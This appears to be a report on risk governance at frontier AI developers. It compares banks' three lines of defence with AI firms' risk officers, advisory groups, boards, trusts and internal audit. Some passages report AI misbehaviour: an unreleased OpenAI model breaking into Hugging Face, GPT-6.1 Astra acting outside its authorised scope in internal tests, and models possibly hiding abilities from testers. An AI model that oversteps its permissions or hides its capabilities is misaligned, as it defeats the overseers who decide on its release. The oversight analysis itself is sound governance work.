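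Credit Suisse fits that description. The first-line risk team could assume that the credit risk department would act if the breach was serious, and the credit risk department could assume that the business was dealing with its client. If one person had been responsible, that person could not have made either assumption.

Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto made a more detailed case in a 2015 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. As Schuett summarises it, they found four weaknesses in the model. Banks had rewarded the first line for profit when profit and safety conflicted. The second line was too close to the people it monitored and could adopt their attitude to risk, and it often lacked the skill to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depended on the individuals who did it. Arndorfer and Minto proposed treating external auditors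 and bank supervisors as a fourth line, working closely with internal audit, to bring in people whose careers do not depend on the bank's management.

Outside supervisors and auditors had a mixed record in these cases. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had 31 findings open when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's review blamed its own staff for not making the bank fix its problems fast enough. The bank's external auditor had approved its accounts two weeks before the collapse. At JPMorgan, Senate investigators found that the bank had left information about the portfolio out of its reports to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They also found that the supervisor had failed to follow up on the breaches it knew about. A fourth line can fail in the same ways as the second, by depending on what the bank chooses to disclose or by finding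 a problem and not making the bank fix it.

Defenders of the three lines blame how banks have applied them. Schuett accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but does not think they discredit the model. He suggests that banks may have implemented it badly before past crises. The commission's remedies are consistent with this view, since it wanted to keep risk and audit staff separate and to make individual non-executive directors personally responsible for protecting their independence.

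The three cases largely support this defence. In each, the second line was understaffed, deferential or leaderless, and someone in the bank had the information needed to see the danger. But if every failure is blamed on bad implementation, no failure can count as evidence against the model. A bank pays its first line to make money, so the first line usually has more status, better pay and easier access to the chief executive. The second line will therefore tend to be weak unless the board works constantly to strengthen it. This weakness is a predictable result of the model, and a company adopting the model should plan for it.

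These cases alone are also a poor basis for judging the model, because inquiries are held after disasters, not after a risk officer talks a trader out of a bad position. The statistical studies include banks that had no such disasters. They give the model some support, but they do not prove that risk officers caused the better results.

### What carries over to AI companies

The clearest lesson for an AI company is that people can respond to a breached limit by changing how the risk is measured. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both adopted a calculation that made the breach smaller. An AI company could do the same if a new model crossed a threshold in its safety framework and the research team then decided that the test had been too harsh. Sometimes the team would be right, and JPMorgan's staff also argued that their old model overstated the risk. A company can protect itself with a rule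 that keeps the old limit in force until people outside the team in breach have tested the new measure.

The evidence on standing also seems likely to apply to AI companies, because it concerns rank, pay and access to the board more than anything specific to finance. A chief risk officer at an AI company who reports to the executive in charge of a launch will probably have as much trouble as her counterparts in banks. Schuett doubts how far findings from other industries apply, since AI companies concentrate on research and a general-purpose technology poses broader risks than most products. He expects the way a company implements the three lines model to matter more than whether the company adopts it.

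Banks have several supports that AI companies mostly lack. Bank supervisors can examine internal records, order changes and restrict a bank's business, and they assign dedicated staff to the largest banks. The European Commission has had comparable powers over general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. Banks also have detailed standards, developed over decades, for capital, lending and model review.

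The lack of data on losses may be the hardest gap to close. Banks lose small amounts every day, so they can check their risk estimates against actual losses. Ellul and Yerramilli could calculate each bank's tail risk from about a dozen bad trading days a year. An AI company has records of minor failures, such as harmful answers or broken safeguards, but it may have no past example of the worst harm it is trying to prevent. Its share price would be a poor substitute for such data, because much of that harm would fall on people who own no shares in it.

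## Risk officers, advisory groups and boards at AI companies

The bank studies suggest that a risk officer's standing matters more than whether the post exists. AI companies set out the standing of their own risk bodies in safety frameworks, stock market filings and agreements with regulators. At the leading developers, executives make the first decision on a model, and a board, committee or trust may review that decision. Only some of these reviewers can reverse it.

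### Anthropic: an officer, a board and a trust

Under Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, one member of staff serves as Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees the resources for implementing it, and decides what any unclear wording means. The first officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, succeeded him in October 2024.

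The officer's most important document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers every publicly available model and the riskiest models used internally. Staff specialists draft it, and colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer read the report and this criticism, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. Since both must approve, the officer can apparently block a decision, though he would have to oppose the head of the company to do so.

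The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They receive the report and the internal criticism. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, yet defend going ahead partly because its models add little to a danger that other companies create anyway. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if this argument plays a major role in the decision, but not otherwise. The chief executive and the officer handle the report first, so they will usually be the first to judge how large a role the argument plays.

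Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. In each Risk Report, it has to review risky internal deployments since the last report and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. The board and the Trust get the fullest account of those deployments only after the model is in use.

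More about both bodies became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the full board is chaired by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

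The Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. It is meant to have five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it, and its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The Trust itself appointed Bernanke. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors, according to Anthropic (2026).

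In April 2026 the Trust gained some ways to check what executives tell it. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the Trust may now request an external review of a Risk Report and approves the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief the Trust regularly. The Trust still has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. To remove him, it would have to persuade the directors it elects to do so, or replace them with others who would.

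### OpenAI: an advisory group and a board committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The group can therefore raise an objection with the chief executive, but he can overrule it.

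OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI made it an independent committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Its powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the memorandum with California, Kolter may observe meetings of the company's board and see the safety information it receives, so he does not depend entirely on what executives choose to send him.

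In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to its existing Preparedness Framework, to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. The new document has a section on who is responsible for managing risk. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

### From a test result to the board: GPT-6 Astra

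GPT-6 Astra had to pass through all of these stages in the summer of 2026. In early August OpenAI judged that the model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its framework. After more evaluations, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

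That evaluation result triggers a stricter rule. For a model at the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment. At the Critical level, it must also do so during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to achieve this, and the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. The chief executive can reject it without breaching the framework. Finally, the Safety and Security Committee can ask whether the safeguards are good enough and, under the 2025 terms, halt the release.

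OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Two days is very little time for a part-time committee to examine a case of this kind, so any serious review must have started well before the public announcement. Board review works as a release gate only if the committee receives the evidence before executives decide.

OpenAI has been changing these rules since August. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement came after the first finding on Astra and after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they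 continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The company was still working on a framework to turn such practices into rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November a model needed to pass a safety review at each step from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then by outsiders. This extends formal approval to earlier stages, where a capable model can already do damage. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, wording that leaves open which decisions reach them. OpenAI's *Safety* page did not list the new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so the 2025 text was apparently still in force almost three months after the promise to replace it.

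Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left soon after the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would let safety engineers influence model development, product design and launch decisions much earlier. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

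Chen's argument has some merit. In August, Glaese told reporters that research staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An executive in charge of both research and safety can give that order herself, while a separate safety chief might have had to ask for it. But she is also responsible for research progress. If she were the executive who monitors risk for the purposes of EU law, OpenAI could not rely on the presumption of compliance in Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice.

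### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils for approval. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* named three that might review and approve the company's plan when a model came close to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) If a model reached such a capability, the company could not release it generally until the appropriate body judged the safety argument adequate. According to the company's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The councils formally had more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which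 can only recommend, but senior executives ran them, and the framework did not specify which council had to approve which model.

Meta and xAI disclosed much less. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) described a leadership team that could approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards, after a review by the research or product teams and other specialists. It gave no board committee a part in the decision. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 stated that the company intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as hacking and loss of control. Such owners belong to the first line of defence, and xAI described no separate body with the power to stop a release.

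The table sets out the formal position of each body. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the 2025 documents.

| Body | Members | Reporting line | Information it receives | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | One member of staff; co-founders first held the post | Decides with the chief executive; both inform the board and Trust | Risk Report, internal criticism, reports of breaches of the policy | Approves jointly; can apparently withhold approval |
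| Anthropic: board | Majority elected by the Trust; Narasimhan and Liddell sit on the safety and risk committee | Answers to the Trust and shareholders, who elect it | Risk Reports and internal criticism, after the executive decision; quarterly updates on reported breaches | Approval needed only if comparison with rivals is a major part of the case |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five intended, including Shah (chair), Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs | Independent of management | As the board, plus regular briefings; can request an external review | Same approval right as the board; can also replace most directors |
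| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from across the company | OpenAI's leadership | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards | Advises |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Foundation directors, chaired by Kolter | Foundation's board | Kolter can observe the company's board and see its safety information | Oversees; can halt a release |
| Google DeepMind: review councils | Executives and other staff | Company management | Response plans and safety arguments | Approve |
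| Meta: leadership team | Senior managers | Company management | Risk assessments and specialists' reviews | Approves |
| xAI: risk owners | Staff assigned to each risk | Not specified | Not specified | Reduce risks in their area; no stated veto |

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, to the public in October 2026. At the end of September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved the release. The model had sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

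OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company gave up a planned release of its leading product while rivals kept releasing theirs, which makes the decision better evidence than any passage in a framework. The levels in the Preparedness Framework mainly measure what a model can do. Astra's fault was in how it behaved, so the decision probably depended on somebody judging that its behaviour was not good enough.

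It is harder to tell whose judgement led to the delay. OpenAI describes the decision as the company's own. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended the delay and the chief executive agreed, the system of advice worked. If the Safety and Security Committee imposed it on reluctant executives, it would be much stronger evidence of independent power. The executives may also have needed no persuading. The break-in at Hugging Face had already brought OpenAI under close scrutiny, and another agent that exceeded its permissions would have done the company great harm, so it had commercial reasons to wait. Similarly, a bank board's decision to cut risk just after a scandal is weak evidence of what the board will do five years later.

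The delay also affected only one model. OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, on 26 October, and by early November its website listed GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest advances.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

OpenAI held a model back although no published rule plainly required it to, whereas Anthropic had such a rule and dropped it. Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model unless adequate safeguards were in place. If a model needed safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. But the commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

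Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Its reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

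Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on what the paused company's customers do. Suppose that 100 million people use AI models. The careful company serves 40 million of them, at one unit of risk per million users, and its rivals serve 60 million at two units per million. The total risk is 40 + 120 = 160. If the careful company withdraws and all its users go to the rivals, the total rises to 200. If only a quarter of them go and the rest do without, it falls to 140. The break-even point is one half, because the careful company's risk per user is half that of its rivals. More generally, a pause raises the total when

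share of users who switch > (careful company's risk per user) ÷ (rivals' risk per user).

The figures are invented, but the formula shows where people can disagree. A company that thinks it is far safer than its rivals will calculate that almost any pause does harm, and it has an obvious interest in thinking so. The calculation applies best to the misuse of models that people could get elsewhere. It is less useful for deciding whether to train a much more powerful model, because the danger may then come from whoever succeeds first. A pause might allow time for safety work, or it might only change who succeeds first. The formula also leaves out the chance that one company's pause would persuade other companies or a government to act.

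Some commitments to delay remain for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that most worries the critics. Anthropic has since made explicit that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases too.

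Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic's conduct, charging that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly steps that Anthropic had taken anyway, including delaying its Mythos model, applying strict filters against biological misuse and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reproduces Calvin's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He accepts that Anthropic's steps came at substantial cost but remains critical of the company.

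Amodei's list answers the charge that Anthropic no longer cares about safety, but not the complaint about commitments. A pledge matters most when the people who made it would rather go ahead, and a record of voluntary restraint cannot show what they will do then. The old pledge also gave the board and the Trust something definite to check, namely whether the safeguards were adequate. Now they have to judge whether an argument about risks, benefits and competitors is sound, which is much harder for directors who do not build models.

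They now have more material for that judgement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Schuett works, points out that a Risk Report lets Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's level of risk unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning could help regulators, but the company issuing it would still be adding to the risk.

Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. So the two people a pledge constrains can propose removing it, and the Trust has no veto. The Trust could oppose a change only by persuading the directors it elects or by replacing them.

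### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit took the drastic step of removing Sam Altman as chief executive because, it said, he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had clear legal authority to do this. It had been set up so that investors could not control it, and most of its members had no shares in the company.

Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to lose a lot of money if an upcoming share sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the removal and then signed the letter. Two of the directors who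 had voted with him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board as part of the settlement. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for the new board and found that the removal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

The crisis shows that a board with full formal power and no shares to protect can still lose to employees and investors who can take the company's value elsewhere, although this board was not trying to stop a dangerous model. The directors made defeat more likely by giving almost no public reasons for their decision. Staff who might have accepted a specific charge had only a vague one to weigh against losing their leader and, for many, a large sum of money.

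The power to delay a release is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive. A delay costs the company some weeks of sales and gives few employees a reason to resign. It also leaves time to run more tests and reconsider. In 2025, OpenAI's committee gained the right to halt a release. On this view, that right may be more useful in practice than the Anthropic Trust's control over the board, though the Trust's power is larger.

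### Can such a body be independent?

Anthropic's officer, OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's councils are not fully independent by the Institute of Internal Auditors' standard, because their members work for the company whose models they judge. Several also have a great deal of money at stake. According to Anthropic's October prospectus, Kaplan and McCandlish each hold more than 240 million shares, and the seven co-founders together hold about 1.7 billion, including some stock options. KSL put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. An officer with that many shares stands to lose far more from a fall in the share price than any salary could make up.

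A founder has a kind of standing that a hired risk officer lacks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic plans five classes of common stock and is selling only one to the public. The founders will jointly control another, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Financial Express explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so a co-founder who served as Responsible Scaling Officer would have as much say over it as Dario Amodei. He could probably refuse to approve a model without fearing for his job. But he might not want to, because the same holding that protects him gives him a reason to see the evidence in a favourable light, and his own research team may have built the model.

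The trustees have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They own no shares and choose new trustees themselves, although Anthropic's board chose the first ones. But most of what they know about a model comes from the executives. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker, a physicist and experts on global health and national security can recognise a weak argument. They are less likely to notice that a test gave the model too little time, which the risk staff noticed in the earlier hypothetical example. The right to request an external review should help if the trustees know when to use it.

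Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is independent only as long as those two groups tolerate it, and in 2023 employees brought down OpenAI's board. Anthropic has nevertheless begun to promote its structure to investors. It launched its roadshow, the presentations that precede a share sale, on 10 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements* page. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value. That warning would make it somewhat harder for shareholders to complain later that a delay surprised them. The trustees can also address the public directly, as they did in the closing commentary of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). A trustee willing to object there could embarrass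 the company without dismissing anyone.

At OpenAI the conflict of interest is partly institutional. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, a charity that owned about 26% of the company after the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation's grants depend on the value of that stake, so it can benefit from a release even if no committee member profits personally. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed an open letter to the board, the committee and the advisory group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a public reply from the company's research leaders, who denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging an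 internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". No court has yet tested the claim, but it comes from the office that negotiated Kolter's access to the company's board a year earlier.

Some critics argue that no body inside a company should have the last word. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this argument about a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in 2026. Under the draft, as he describes it, the federal government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this would in practice leave Anthropic to decide whether to stop. He grants that the company has reason to fear a hostile administration with wide discretion, and suggests letting state attorneys general petition the court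 as well. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

Wiblin's objection is strongest for decisions where the company's interest and the public's diverge most, such as whether to keep training a model that its own staff consider dangerous. For the hundreds of smaller decisions that come before, a court would be too slow and would know too little. Insiders have to find the problems, because only they see the logs every day, but that is not a reason for insiders with large shareholdings to also decide whether a problem is serious enough to stop for. A company could leave finding problems to its officer or advisory group and give a body without shares a veto over the decision whether to stop, with its own access to evidence and enough time to use it. OpenAI's committee comes closest to having that veto. A release that executives wanted and the committee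 stopped would show that the veto works, but it is unclear whether the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was such a case.

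## Internal audit of an AI developer

A board committee that can halt a release needs to know when to do so, but most of its information comes from executives who want the release to go ahead. Internal audit, the third line of defence, gives the board a source of information that does not depend on those executives.

An internal auditor examines how an AI developer tests and approves its models. For example, after a safety tester has asked a model for help with growing a dangerous virus and recorded how far it got, the auditor asks how the testers chose their questions, whether the people who approved the model received the testers' report first, and what happened to an objection that one tester raised. The auditor then tells the board how far it can rely on the process. The directors cannot judge this from the test scores, because a model can pass every test at a company where the process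 is broken.

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, reserves the term "internal audit" for a team that is independent of senior management, reports to the board and judges whether risk management works. AI researchers often use the term more broadly, for any check by a company's own staff. Schuett's definition excludes a red team of employees, however good it is, and researchers who criticise a draft risk report for the chief executive. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive advises it on how much to trust those reports.

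### Schuett's argument and its limits

Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning, and the methods for measuring them are new. Schuett therefore expects some of a developer's risk assessments to be flawed. The company may never test for a certain capability, or a model may behave differently in use than in the laboratory. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it. Most tests also show what a model does but not why, which would be a serious weakness if a model learned to hide its abilities from testers.

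Auditors could look for all of these faults. Schuett suggests that they compare the company's choice of tests with other developers' choices, and that they challenge biased readings of the results as staff discuss them. Auditors would lose their independence if, in those discussions, they helped decide what a result means.

The safety framework gives auditors a more specific task. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would have been so expensive that the staff involved had strong reasons to judge the safeguards adequate, or to comply only on paper. Auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Anthropic has since dropped its pledge, which makes the auditor's task harder. An auditor can confirm that the right people read the company's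 argument for going ahead and the internal criticism of it, but has no agreed standard for judging the argument itself.

Schuett also uses OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 as a warning, because the directors reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld important information from them. He does not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome, but written findings might have given the directors something specific to show the staff. He adds that auditors could serve as a confidential contact for whistleblowers.

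Schuett acknowledges three limits of internal audit. One is that it can cause friction, because researchers and executives may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear what an audit will find. Audits can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example shows that haste can be expensive, but it is weaker evidence for internal audit, since an auditor of risk management might not have caught a chatbot's factual errors.

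Senior management can also capture the audit team, because executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Schuett therefore wants outside assessors as well. AI companies that pay auditors in shares have a further problem, because a finding that delays a launch may cost the auditors money.

The benefits of internal audit depend on people able and willing to spot bad practice. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who cannot read a test log has to accept the testers' explanation of it. Schuett proposes recruiting professional auditors and training them in AI, and training some AI governance specialists in auditing.

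His case rests mainly on reasoning, though he also cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and one that found that audits of computer systems can improve information security. Those results may not carry over to AI developers. Fraud usually leaves traces in a company's records, and auditors have decades of practice in finding them, but a dangerous capability that nobody tested for may leave no trace.

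### What to audit, and how long the findings last

Schuett did not work out how a developer would set up an audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers four choices: what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they carry out audits and what information they see.

They distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. They rate each kind by how quickly its findings go out of date, what it costs and how much it disrupts releases.

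| Level of audit | Example of a question for the auditors | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities give accurate results? | Fast | High | High |
| System | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could staff contain it? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low |
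| All three combined | Do the board's decisions reflect the technical risks? | Slowly | High | Medium |

Audit findings about a model become outdated fastest because models change and attackers keep finding ways around the safeguards. Model audits also need scarce specialists, whereas governance audits consist mostly of interviews and document reviews.

Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on reasoned judgement and did not measure how long any audit's findings remained true or what an audit cost. They rate governance findings as durable because decision rights and oversight structures seldom change. This rating looks optimistic after a year in which Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and OpenAI began to rewrite its own.

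An audit at any one level misses some problems. Auditors who examine only the model will not learn whether a thief could copy it. Those who examine the surrounding systems can tell whether the company would notice an attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. A governance audit can find no problems even when the technology fails. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but did not patch known security flaws, which hackers then exploited.

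One paper advises auditors to start from a risk instead of a department. If the risk is that criminals use a model for a major cyberattack, the auditors trace the steps that lead to the damage and list the controls along the way. These include the tests for hacking ability, the filters on the model's answers, the monitoring of users, the incident response and the decision to release. They then choose which controls to examine first. An illustrative plan in the paper allots 100 days to the tests, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. The total is more than one auditor could work in a year, so even a modest programme needs a small team.

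### Who does the audit, how often and with what access

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or employ a chief audit executive who brings in specialists when needed. Gomez and colleagues favour the third option.

In-house auditors learn how a company works in practice, and they can study secret material without taking it outside the company's secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive information and may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services. A developer with a chief audit executive on staff can hire an expert on sabotage by AI systems for one audit and withhold the most dangerous files from that expert. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked under a similar restriction when it reviewed Anthropic's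 report on sabotage risk. It relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence directly.

If the chief audit executive decides what the specialists see, the specialists add little independence unless the chief audit executive is also independent. The board therefore has to protect that person's job, pay and budget from the other executives.

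The usual interval between audits is also too long for AI. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier releases at roughly 110 days, so three releases could happen between annual audits. Even a rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases.

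Internal auditors would still audit governance and slow-changing systems annually, but return sooner after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. Software can check some controls continuously, such as who has access to an unreleased model, but somebody then has to audit the software. Constant audits would also take safety staff away from their work.

Updating the audit plan takes far fewer resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues recommend doing so several times a year and give an example of how quickly priorities can change. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that human hackers were still closely directing attacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

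Access is the hardest of the four choices. Professional standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access to information. At a frontier developer, this could include a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Minutes and organisation charts are much less sensitive, but they show only what the company intends, so auditors also need interviews and incident records to find out what people do. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

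For the most sensitive material, they suggest isolated rooms from which auditors cannot copy anything, or access limited by time and number of queries. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had limited access of this kind to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. If a company refuses even this limited access, its auditors should give the board only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

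### A worked example: five releases and one gate

Suppose the board of an invented developer asks whether its release gate operated as written for the last five models. The gate works like OpenAI's, which Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, describes: an advisory group recommends, the chief executive decides and a board committee can halt the release. The invented company's safety framework sets four conditions:

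- testers must examine the version of the model that the company will release;
- the advisory group must make its recommendation before the chief executive decides;
- the chief executive must answer every recorded objection in writing before deciding;
- the board's safety committee must receive the papers at least five working days before release.

The chief audit executive assigns two auditors and hires an outside machine-learning engineer, who works on the company's premises. She leaves out a third auditor who was on the testing team until last spring, because he would be judging work he had helped to design.

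The auditors collect the version of the framework in force at each release, the test reports, the advisory group's minutes, the signed decisions, the register of objections and the emails used to send papers to the committee. They also read a random sample of 40 test logs for each model. The engineer checks whether the company tested the same version it released by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a model's files, and it changes if anything in the files changes. She can do this inside the company's secure systems, so nobody has to hand over the weights.

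The fingerprints differ for three models. The company compressed Model D to make it cheaper to run, then repeated the required tests. It trained Models C and E for another week after testing and did not test them again.

| Model | Testers examined the released version | Recommendation came before decision | Chief executive answered objections | Committee had five working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
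| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | None recorded | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes, with repeat tests after compression | Yes | Yes | No, two days |
| E | No | Yes | No, one left open | No, one day |

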